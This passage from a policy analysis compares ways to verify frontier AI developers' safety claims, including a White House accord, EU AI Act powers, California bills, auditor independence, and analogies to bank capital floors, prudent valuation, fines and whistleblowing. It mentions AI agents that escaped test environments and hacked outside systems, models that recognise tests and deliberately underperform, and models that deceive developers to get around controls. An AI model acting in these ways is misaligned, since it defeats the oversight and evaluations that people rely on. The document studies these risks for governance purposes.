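This is close to how a listed company organizes its accounts, with internal controls, internal auditors, an outside auditor and an audit committee. But the accord has no equivalent of the PCAOB, so no public body sets the auditor's standards, inspects its work or can bar it for a bad job. The accord also creates no new legal duties, and Trump called it "morally binding". Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, describes it as formalizing self-regulation, though it leaves room for later laws.

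The board committee could still be useful, because an internal team that reports to independent directors can take safety warnings to them when executives don't want to listen. On the day of the signing, the New York Times reported that OpenAI's executives had dismissed internal safety warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems. Whether directors act on the warnings they receive depends on the company, and the public may never find out if they did.

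The accord set no dates at first. Stan (2026) reports in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* that in December the six companies agreed to form the internal team and hire an outside auditor by December 31, 2026. By January 31, 2027, they are to have minimum internal standards for their technical controls and to aim for a first meeting of the board committee. So a company can hire its auditor a month before it has the standards the auditor might check, and there is no deadline for the auditor to finish.

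Londono's *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution* calls the accord "in many ways a positive step" but says it leaves other questions about governing advanced AI unanswered. Londono was writing for the Cato Institute, which generally favors light regulation. Alex Pascal of Harvard's Berkman Klein Center, who is much less satisfied, says in Duball's *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* that only robust legal liability, regulation and an end to the race between developers will reduce the risks.

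A federal law could fill some of these gaps. Congress has a draft, the Great American AI Act, with a part on independent verification, but Duball describes Congress as at an impasse. House Speaker Mike Johnson told reporters that advances in the technology had made an earlier House AI task force's ideas obsolete.

### The European Commission's powers

Since August 2, 2026, the European Commission has been able to enforce the AI Act's rules on general-purpose models. It can demand documents from a developer. If those aren't enough to determine whether the developer is complying, or if the Commission suspects a serious risk across the EU, it can evaluate the model itself or appoint independent experts to do so. It can also require access to the model through its API or by other technical means, including source code.

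If the Commission finds a problem, it can order the developer to reduce the risk, or to restrict, withdraw or recall the model. It can also fine the developer up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with €20 billion in turnover, the maximum is €600 million. Refusing to give an evaluator access is also grounds for a fine.

The EU's code of practice also expects signatories to use qualified outside evaluators for their riskiest models. The developer chooses these evaluators, and it may go ahead without any if it searched early and found nobody suitable. The Commission's own evaluations are therefore the only ones in the European system where the developer has no say over who evaluates the model.

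The Commission has yet to show how well this works. On December 4, 2026, Reuters, citing Bloomberg, reported that the Commission planned to open formal investigations of Anthropic and OpenAI as soon as that month, after both disclosed that AI agents had escaped test environments and hacked other systems. Some lawyers argue that the Act's research exemption covers such testing, according to The Next Web. If they are right, the Commission's powers are weakest for unreleased models, which outsiders already find hardest to examine. The Commission might also need American permission to examine a model, as it did with Anthropic's Mythos in the spring.

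### How the arrangements compare

The table sets these arrangements beside the audit of an American listed company and a proposal that Anthropic published in June 2026.

| Arrangement | Who chooses the reviewer | Who pays | Access the reviewer is sure of | Who sees the result | What follows a bad one |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Audit of a listed company | Independent directors | The company | All the records needed to sign | The public sees the opinion | The SEC can reject the accounts |
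| California's SB 813 | The developer, if it wants a review | Usually the developer | None | Whoever the developer and reviewer agree on | Nothing automatic, but a court may consider it |
| White House accord | The developer | The developer | None specified | The board committee | The committee should see that the company fixes it |
| Anthropic's proposal | The developer, from qualified evaluators | Not specified | Unredacted risk report, best models, answers to questions | The public | Public criticism, though Anthropic's chief executive also wants power to block releases |
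| EU AI Act | The Commission | The Commission | Documents and the model, backed by fines | The Commission | Orders to fix, restrict or withdraw the model, and fines |

Only the EU's system has reviewers whom the developer neither chooses nor pays. The accord commits developers to hiring a reviewer but doesn't say who would qualify. Under SB 813, California will eventually have a list of qualified reviewers, but developers won't have to hire any of them. A federal rule requiring the six companies to choose from a list like California's would improve on both, though they could still pick the most lenient reviewer on it.

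### Private reviewers or government testers?

Anthropic's proposal is the most detailed case for private reviewers with legal backing, and the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection reproduces its terms. Developers would have to engage an evaluator regularly, starting within six months of the law. The evaluator could not have a financial interest in the developer. It would publish a review of the developer's latest risk report, covering whether the redactions were appropriate and whether it disagreed with the risk ratings. The developer generally could not restrict what the evaluator published, except for confidential information.

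These terms would make permanent much of what Anthropic has voluntarily granted METR and would bind competitors that have granted less. That serves Anthropic's interests as well as the public's, but it doesn't make the terms worse. The weakness is that the developer still chooses the evaluator and could decline to invite back one that published a harsh review.

Demis Hassabis, who leads Google DeepMind, proposed a different kind of private body in July 2026. *What AI labs' safety pledges still don't solve* (Rubio-Licht, 2026) reports that it would resemble the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), and that by September Anthropic, Google and OpenAI were discussing a body to test models before release. FINRA regulates American stockbrokers, is funded by their fees and answers to the SEC. A shared body would prevent any one developer from firing its reviewer. But FINRA has thousands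 of member firms, while a handful of AI developers would provide most of the money and much of the expertise. If three of them objected to a test, the body might struggle to keep it.

Microsoft, which builds its own models, wants governments to do more of the work themselves. Its *AI Safety Can’t Wait* (December 2026) calls for mandatory government testing before the most advanced models are released, alongside developers' own tests and assessments by qualified third parties. Microsoft argues that these models may have new abilities and that their risks are poorly understood, and that governments have expertise and sensitive data that private firms lack. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has compared the necessary rules to those for aircraft and says authorities should block or reverse the release of models that fail.

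The case for government testers is strongest when tests involve classified knowledge, such as how to build a weapon. Government testers also don't need the developer's fees, but they depend on politicians, who can have as much at stake in the result as the developer does. The American testing center stopped publishing its findings, reportedly because the administration told it to. A public tester needs protection from political pressure, such as fixed terms for its members, funding that officials can't withdraw after an unwelcome report, and a legal duty to publish at least its conclusions.

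It also needs enough money to test. METR's investigation of OpenAI's Hugging Face incident used about $400,000 worth of access to AI models, according to *California is deciding who may verify AI*. On a budget of $10 million a year, the American center could pay for the model access in 25 such investigations annually, with nothing left for staff or other costs.

### Is the science ready for auditors?

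The California Chamber of Commerce opposed AB 1405 as "premature". According to Citizen Portal, its representative, Laura Bennett, told legislators that AI auditing lacked objective standards and professional frameworks for judging auditors. She argued that a registry without clear standards would lead to uneven audits and distrust. Rob Ellerveld of the Transparency Coalition answered that business would not work without audited financial statements, and that registered auditors could give the public similar confidence in AI.

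The Chamber represents companies that would have to pay for audits, but its point about standards is sound. Even METR was unsure how to interpret much of Anthropic's evidence, and official approval of a risk rating could make the rating look more certain than it is. In 2024 Anthropic also said that nobody yet knew which standards were appropriate, but unlike the Chamber, it wanted to build a trial version of the system to find out. It has since called for binding tests.

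AI reviewers can begin with facts they can confirm, such as the number of test runs, just as auditors checked hard-to-value assets before there was a complete science of valuation. The science of evaluating AI safety is still immature, which is a good reason not to let private reviewers certify models as safe and not to give developers legal protection for passing a review, but it doesn't justify letting developers choose who checks facts like the number of runs.

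### Reviewers' ties to companies and movements

Auditing firms have a stake in this debate because a legal requirement for audits would bring them customers. In *Schellman CEO*, Desai (2026) criticizes the White House accord for not specifying who may act as an auditor, what independence requires or how to handle conflicts of interest. Desai runs Schellman, which sells accredited AI assurance. BABL AI, which also audits AI systems, supported AB 1405, and its chief executive testified at a hearing on the bill.

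The accord's text supports Desai's criticism. Desai points out that a firm could help design a developer's controls and then judge them, or could agree to a scope so narrow that it leaves out the main risks. A favorable report would satisfy the accord in both cases. Desai's recommendation of accreditation "where appropriate" deserves more caution, because it would favor firms like Schellman that are already accredited. A small research group might understand a model's behavior far better than an accredited firm that knows mainly about security procedures.

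Nonprofit evaluators have different ties to developers. METR takes no payment from them, but OpenAI provided the $400,000 of access for the Hugging Face investigation for free. METR needed that access to do the work, and the gift isn't evidence that METR softened its findings. Still, a reviewer that can't afford its own testing depends on the goodwill of the company it is investigating. The model METR used was also from the same family as one that took part in the attack, so a fault common to both could have affected the investigation.

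People who can test a leading model have often worked for a company that makes one. Beth Barnes, who founded METR, previously worked at OpenAI. Banning everyone with that background would exclude many of the best reviewers. A ban on negotiating for a job during a review, like the one in the earlier version of AB 1405, would exclude far fewer experts and address the more direct temptation to please a prospective employer.

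Other critics worry more about reviewers' beliefs than their funding. Effective altruism is a movement that tries to do the most good with limited resources, and many of its members consider AI a threat to human survival. In March 2024 VentureBeat reported that some NIST staff were threatening to resign over the expected appointment of Paul Christiano to the government's new AI safety institute, partly because of his links to the movement. Christiano had founded the research center from which METR grew. The appointment went ahead the next month.

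METR agreed with Anthropic's reassuring rating in four of its reviews, although one would expect any bias from such links to make it exaggerate danger. A more plausible worry is that reviewers and safety staff who have read the same papers and know the same people will overlook the same things. Disclosing funding and past jobs would not fix that, but appointing some reviewers from other fields, such as bank supervision, aviation or military security, might help.

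### Applying the Gujarat rules to AI

Paying reviewers from a common fund would be the easiest of the four Gujarat changes to copy. No reviewer would lose income by giving a developer an unfavorable review. If a law charged ten developers $5 million a year each, it would raise $50 million, five times the American center's annual budget. The fee would be small for companies that spend billions on computing.

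Random assignment is harder because there are so few qualified reviewers. If only three organizations can test a model for help with biological weapons, and one of them designed the developer's own tests, only two are left to draw from. Reviewers also get better at examining a company as they learn its systems. A regulator could instead assign each developer a reviewer for two or three years and then switch to another, so that the developer never chooses its reviewer and the reviewer still has time to learn the company's systems.

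Rechecking suits some AI tests unusually well because a second team can use an exact copy of the model. Suppose a reviewer has skewed the results of 10 out of 50 tests, and a regulator gives each test a 20% chance of being repeated by another team. If repeating a skewed test always exposes it, there is about an 11% chance that none of the ten is caught. Rechecking works much less well for opinions than for scores, because a second reviewer who rates a risk as "low" instead of "very low" has not shown that the first was dishonest.

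Paying reviewers for accuracy requires knowing the right answer. The Gujarat researchers could measure the smoke again, but nobody can measure the true chance that a model will cause a catastrophe. A regulator could partly solve this by planting an ability or a hidden goal in one of the models reviewers examine, without telling them which one, and paying more to those who find what was planted.

The factories had a reason to respond to honest reports because the reports went to Gujarat's regulator, which could shut a factory down. Under the White House accord, by contrast, the outside auditor reports to a committee of the developer's own board.

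## How should a regulator treat a claim that cannot be verified?

A regulator that can't check a claim can still limit how much depends on it. Bank regulators set a minimum for the risk figures that banks calculate themselves, make deductions from values that nobody can confirm, and refuse some kinds of internal estimate. AI regulators could copy all these rules, though each would deny a developer some credit for good private evidence. Fines can deter lies if regulators catch enough of them, but not false claims that the developer believes.

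### A floor under the bank's own figure

Some banks have understated the risk weights that they calculate for themselves. The Basel Committee's *Finalising Basel III* (2017) accepts that a bank's own model should measure risk more accurately than a supervisor's standard formula, but warns that banks have an incentive to minimize the result. The Committee compromised by setting an output floor, which prevents a bank's risk-weighted assets from falling below 72.5% of what the standard formulas give. If the standard formulas give 100, a bank whose model gives 50 must use 72.5, while a bank whose model gives 80 may use 80.

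The 72.5% figure came from a negotiation, so AI regulators have no reason to copy it. According to Euromoney's *Banks breathe a little sigh of relief as Basel III is completed*, disagreement about the level delayed the agreement by a year, and the result was halfway between the 70% and 75% that the market expected.

The floor applies to the bank's total, so a high figure for one set of assets can make up for a low figure for another. Suppose the standard method gives 100 for each of two portfolios, and the bank's model gives 40 for the first and 110 for the second. The total of 150 is above the floor of 145, so the bank can use its figure of 40 for the first portfolio.

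*Basel III output floor set to bind 24% of banks* reports that the Basel Committee expects the floor to raise capital requirements for 24% of banks by 2028, up from 6% at the end of 2021. The projection doesn't show whether the figures the floor overrides are wrong, because the 24% would include a bank with unusually safe loans as well as one that understates its risks.

### Do floors punish accurate banks?

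Suppose two banks each report risk-weighted assets of 50 from their own models, where the standard method gives 100. The first bank's figure is right, but the second's should be 70. Under a floor of 72.5% of the standard figure, both must hold capital for 72.5, which is nearly correct for the second bank and far too much for the first. The first bank could then swap its safest loans for riskier ones with the same standard risk weight, and it would need no extra capital until its own figure passed 72.5. A bank whose own figure is below that level gains nothing by understating it further or by improving its model.

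Bowman (2026), who is in charge of bank supervision at the Federal Reserve, objects more broadly in *Capital Rules for the Real Economy* that requiring too much capital for low-risk activities restricts credit and pushes lending towards less regulated firms. The largest American banks must currently calculate their capital by two methods and apply the higher result, as Mondaq's *Loosening the reins* explains. Bowman considers the double calculation wasteful.

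In March 2026, American regulators proposed a single calculation instead of two. The plan would end the use of banks' own models for credit risk but keep them for market risk, the risk of losses when prices move. Michael Barr, a Federal Reserve governor, voted against it. In *Statement on Bank Capital Proposals by Governor Michael S. Barr* (2026), he objected that the plan rejected the output floor and would instead use the standard result to cap the market-risk requirement. He also wanted to keep two calculations because different methods assess risk in different ways.

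The table shows how the rules would treat a bank in a simplified case where one figure covers all its risk.

| Rule | Model says 50, standard says 100 | Model says 130, standard says 100 |
|---|---|---|
| The bank's model alone | 50 | 130 |
| Basel output floor | 72.5 | 130 |
| Existing American rule for the largest banks | 100 | 130 |
| American proposal for market risk | 50 | 100 |

Under the cap, a bank's own model can lower its capital requirement but can't raise it above the standard figure. If the model shows unusual danger, the bank can ignore that result when it calculates its capital. An AI regulator should instead give full weight to private evidence of danger, because developers have little reason to invent it.

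Floors also need lasting political support. *US blows the floors off Basel III* notes that American regulators had fought to include them in the international agreement. On December 1, 2026, Bowman told Congress that the Federal Reserve should finalize its new rules that month (Schroeder 2026, *Bowman*).

### A standard test for AI models

An AI regulator could set a floor on the protection it requires by using a standard test with a public method and fresh questions each time. Suppose the test assigns a model to one of five levels of protection. The developer could then use private evidence to argue for the next level down, but no lower.

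If the test put a model at level 4 and the developer had excellent private evidence that level 2 was enough, the developer would have to apply level 3. It might have to refuse harmless questions from biologists or delay a release for no benefit. But its evidence would lower the requirement by one level, so it would still have a reason to investigate. Unlike the Basel Committee, the regulator should set a separate floor for each danger, so that a reassuring result on hacking can't offset a worrying one on biology.

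The standard test could set the floor too low for everyone, because a model might recognize the test and deliberately do badly, or the questions might miss the ability that matters. A good result should therefore not excuse a developer from looking further. As models improved, most of the leading ones would also reach level 5, and the test would no longer distinguish between them. A developer with a safer model could then gain at most one level by proving it.

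### A deduction that grows with uncertainty

European banks must follow a rule called prudent valuation, set out in *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2016/101* (2016). For each uncertain input, a bank finds the range of plausible values and picks the point at which it is 90% confident it could sell at that price or better. It deducts the difference between its reported value and this prudent value from its capital, but leaves its published accounts unchanged.

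Suppose a bank owns a loan that will pay $100 million in five years, and values it at $59.3 million using a discount rate of 11%. If the bank thinks buyers might demand any return from 10% to 12%, all equally likely, it can be 90% confident that they would accept 11.8%. At that rate the loan is worth $57.3 million, so the bank deducts about $2 million, before combining this with its other deductions under the regulation's formulas. If the range is instead 8% to 14%, the 90% confidence rate is 13.4% and the deduction is about $6 million.

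This removes one reason for the bank to inflate the value it reports. If the bank reports $62.1 million by choosing 10%, the deduction grows to $4.8 million and the loan still counts as $57.3 million. The bank can still gain by claiming that the range is narrower than it is.

A bank can avoid the deduction for price uncertainty only if it has firm evidence of a tradable price, or reliable data from an active market, and no other source suggests serious uncertainty. If it lacks the data to estimate a range of plausible values, it must use expert judgement to reach the same level of confidence and notify its supervisor. If it can't apply the normal methods, it must deduct the whole unrealized profit and, for assets such as loans, a quarter of the remaining value. For a loan that it bought for $62.1 million and now values at $68.3 million, the deduction would be $21.7 million, which gives the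 bank a strong reason to gather better data.

The Basel rules contain a similar penalty for trading risks with too little price data, which the American proposal would reduce, as Barr notes.

Applied to AI, the rule would have a regulator compare the threshold with the highest plausible score instead of the reported one. Suppose a model solves 40% of a set of dangerous tasks and the developer must add safeguards at 50%. If the set is small, the highest plausible score could be above 50%, and the developer would have to add them. Using more tasks would shrink the margin for chance.

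| Number of tasks | Reported score | Upper limit at 90% confidence | Extra safeguards? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 40% | 53% | Yes |
| 100 | 40% | 46% | No |
| 400 | 40% | 43% | No |

The margin should also cover abilities the testers may have failed to draw out. If extra training might add five points, the 100-task result would rise to 51%, and the developer would need the safeguards.

This would be the most favorable of the bank rules for a developer with good private evidence, because the developer could shrink the margin by running more tests or showing a reviewer its elicitation work. Evidence that nobody else can check should not shrink the margin, or developers would just claim to be certain.

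Regulators should demand more than 90% confidence where a mistake could be catastrophic. A bank with hundreds of assets can absorb poor sales on a tenth of them, but gains elsewhere can't make up for a large loss of life. At 99% confidence, the upper limit for the 100-task test is 51%, even without an allowance for extra training.

Margins based on judgement need checking too. European banks that use expert judgement to set a margin for error in some of their valuation models must compare the results every year with those of the data-based method, on a sample where both can be used. An AI developer could similarly take older tests whose results it later improved with better tools, and check whether its usual margin would have covered the improvement.

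### Refusing some kinds of evidence

Banks could once use their own models to calculate how much capital they needed for operational risk, which is the risk of losses from failed processes, people and systems or from outside events. The Basel Committee withdrew that option in 2017 because some banks' capital had not covered their losses, and because internal models are poor at predicting losses such as fines for misconduct. The replacement formula combines a measure of the bank's income with its actual losses over ten years. Regulators still use the bank's data, but they rely on records of past losses instead of forecasts.

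The Committee also restricted internal models for loans to large companies and other banks, and banned them for shares. It argued that some assets default too rarely to model reliably. If a bank lends to 200 very safe borrowers for five years, and each has a 0.03% chance of defaulting in a year, there is a 74% chance that none will default. If the yearly chance is 0.1%, more than three times as high, there is still a 37% chance that none will. A record without defaults is therefore weak evidence about which rate is right. For the same reason, a record without AI catastrophes is weak evidence about how likely they are.

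Regulators that reject evidence they cannot verify have to find something better to replace it. Travis Hill, who chairs the American agency that insures bank deposits, doubts that a complex standard formula can measure operational risk accurately, according to American Banker's *Basel, G-SIB proposals lower bank capital across the board*. The Federal Reserve's *Proposals to Modernize the Regulatory Capital Framework* (2026) explains that the formula in the American proposal would require less capital for activities with lower past losses, such as investment management. Adjustments like this make a formula fairer but more complicated.

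Mondaq's *US banking agencies propose sweeping overhaul of capital framework* notes that the proposal would end the use of internal models for credit and operational risk. Bowman justified allowing them more widely for market risk by saying that some of the data there are "sufficiently robust". Trading losses also come often enough for regulators to notice when a model is wrong.

An AI regulator could refuse to lower protections on the basis of evidence that cannot be verified. A staff survey would not be enough on its own, nor would an alignment test that the model probably recognized as a test. But a developer would then get no credit for good evidence of these kinds. Applied strictly, this rule might have required protections that Claude Opus 4.6 didn't need, since METR agreed that the model's research risk was very low despite the weak survey evidence.

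A regulator should refuse to rely on a claim it cannot verify only when the claim is reassuring. If most of the researchers surveyed at a developer think a model could replace a colleague, the regulator should take that seriously even if the survey was small.

### What fines can deter

Suppose a false safety claim would earn a developer €300 million by letting it release a model early. If the company's turnover is €20 billion, the maximum European fine is 3% of that, or €600 million. The expected fine reaches €300 million only if the regulator has at least a 50% chance of detecting the lie and imposing the full fine. At a 20% chance, the expected fine is €120 million, which deters only lies worth less than that.

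This assumes that the developer keeps its gain even if the regulator catches it. If the regulator can also take the gain away, the lie is no longer profitable when *p* is above one third. When *p* is 20%, the combined penalty deters lies that would gain the developer up to €150 million. If regulators typically impose only half the maximum fine and the developer keeps the gain, even certain detection would barely deter a lie that gains it €300 million.

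Raising the fine can compensate for weak detection up to a point. If 20% of lies are detected, deterring one worth €300 million to the developer would require a fine of €1.5 billion, or 7.5% of turnover. In its June policy framework, Anthropic (2026) proposes fines that increase with worldwide revenue and repeated violations, and a requirement that developers name the officer mainly responsible for their safety framework. Naming an officer could help because an executive who would suffer personally may be more cautious than a company that can treat a fine as a cost.

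None of this prevents honest mistakes. A developer that believes its claim does not expect to be caught lying, so it sets *p* at zero and ignores the fine. Anthropic did not know that its contractors were using unfiltered models, and a larger fine for lying would not have changed that. A floor or a safety margin, however, gives some protection whether a claim is a lie or a mistake.

Regulators could fine mistakes as well as deliberate lies, which would give developers a reason to look for mistakes. But a developer that found an old one would then have a reason to hide it. Much smaller fines for mistakes that developers promptly disclose would reduce that problem. If regulators fined only deliberate lies, executives could protect themselves by not asking questions.

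### Checking claims against later events

A regulator can expose some mistakes by asking developers for predictions with dates. For example, a developer might predict that no more than 1% of a defined set of attacks will get past its safeguards over the next six months. If testers make 500 such attacks, no more than about five should succeed. If 15 do, the prediction was almost certainly wrong, because a 1% success rate would produce that many far less than once in a thousand times. The regulator could then require a wider safety margin until the developer's predictions improve, much as the operational risk formula uses past losses.

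This doesn't work for rare catastrophes, so regulators need to track smaller failures instead, and it matters which ones developers have to report.

Anthropic proposes a 15-day deadline for reporting critical incidents. Its definition covers stolen or maliciously altered model weights, catastrophic harm, a loss of control that kills or injures someone, and a model that deceives its developer to get around controls in a way that shows increased danger. The *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (Obernolte and Trahan, 2026), the draft bill before Congress, also includes any failure of a model's risk-mitigation measures. The eleven months in which contractors used unfiltered models would probably count as a critical incident under the bill but not under Anthropic's definition.

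The broader definition gives regulators more data on near misses, but it might also cover every successful jailbreak, which could make the serious reports hard to find. Regulators could reasonably compromise by requiring developers to report immediately when a safeguard fails to run, and to report individual jailbreaks as regular totals. But if reported failures lead to stricter requirements, developers will be tempted to record fewer of them, so regulators also need a way to hear about incidents from other people.

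### Whistleblowers

Employees know about abandoned tests and ignored warnings that an outside reviewer may never think to ask about. Suppose ten people know that a developer hid a bad result, and each has a 5% chance of reporting it. If they decide independently, there is a 40% chance that at least one will. Raising each person's chance to 10% raises the chance of at least one report to 65%, which is enough for the €600 million fine to deter the lie worth €300 million. In practice, the ten might all stay silent for the same reason, such as loyalty or shares in the company, so the real chance could be lower.

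Anthropic's framework would require anonymous internal reporting channels for employees and contractors, forbid retaliation against people who report in good faith, and ban contracts that restrict such reports. The draft bill before Congress also has a section against retaliation. These protections help most when somebody has noticed a problem and managers have dismissed it, but they can't reveal a mistake that everyone inside has missed.

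### Liability

If developers had to pay for the harm their models cause, they would have a reason to act on their private evidence even when no regulator could check it. A developer with private doubts about its model's safety would expect to pay more than one with good evidence that its model is safe, whereas a regulatory floor would treat both the same. If developers had to pay even when they hadn't been careless, they would also have a reason to look for honest mistakes.

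Liability is much weaker for the largest disasters. If a company is worth €100 billion and its model causes €1 trillion of damage, the company can pay for at most a tenth of it. The draft bill counts a risk as catastrophic if it could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in property losses. A large developer could pay for damage near the bottom of that range but not for a pandemic. Victims may also struggle to prove which model helped an attacker. Developers may also avoid writing down doubts that could be used against them in court, which would make internal records less useful to reviewers.

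Anthropic argues that obeying a federal safety law should not by itself protect a developer from liability. This is sensible when regulators can't verify a developer's safety claims, because the developer could follow every reporting rule and still be wrong about the danger.

### Who should bear the burden of proof?

When the evidence is inconclusive, the outcome depends on who has to prove their case. The draft bill defines acceptable risk mitigation as mitigation that ensures a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. If a model would bring benefits worth €10 billion and a catastrophe would cost €1 trillion, the benefits outweigh the risk when the chance of a catastrophe is below 1%. If the evidence is consistent with any chance from 0.1% to 5%, the developer can't prove that the model is acceptable and the regulator can't prove that it isn't.

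The best argument for placing the burden on developers is that they hold the information. If doubt counts against them, they have a reason to run better tests and give reviewers access. If the regulator has to prove danger instead, it depends on evidence the developer controls. The people who would suffer from a mistake also never agreed to the risk. Prudent valuation rules take the same approach with banks, which must deduct for uncertainty unless they have good evidence of a price.

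A strict burden of proof, however, could block models that are safe and useful, because nobody can prove that a model lacks every dangerous ability. Large developers could afford years of testing that would ruin small ones. Officials could also abuse the power to declare evidence insufficient, perhaps to punish a company for its politics or to help a rival.

Anthropic offers several safeguards against such abuse. One would require the regulator to go to court to restrict a model. Another would let it act only on specific violations, not on its own view of the risk. These violations include giving an independent evaluator too little time or access, and releasing a model that the developer's own assessment or the evaluator finds to pose a significant risk of catastrophe. The regulator could therefore act on the risk itself only after such a finding. If an evaluator with full access concluded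 that nobody could tell how dangerous the model was, none of the listed violations would clearly apply.

A regulator could handle an unverifiable claim by dividing the burden of proof. The developer would have to justify any protections weaker than the standard test requires, using evidence a reviewer can check, and the regulator would have to justify anything stricter, including a ban, in court. An inconclusive review would leave the standard protections in place. Where even those protections might not prevent a catastrophe, the developer should have to show that release is safe enough, because a model delayed by mistake can still be released later.
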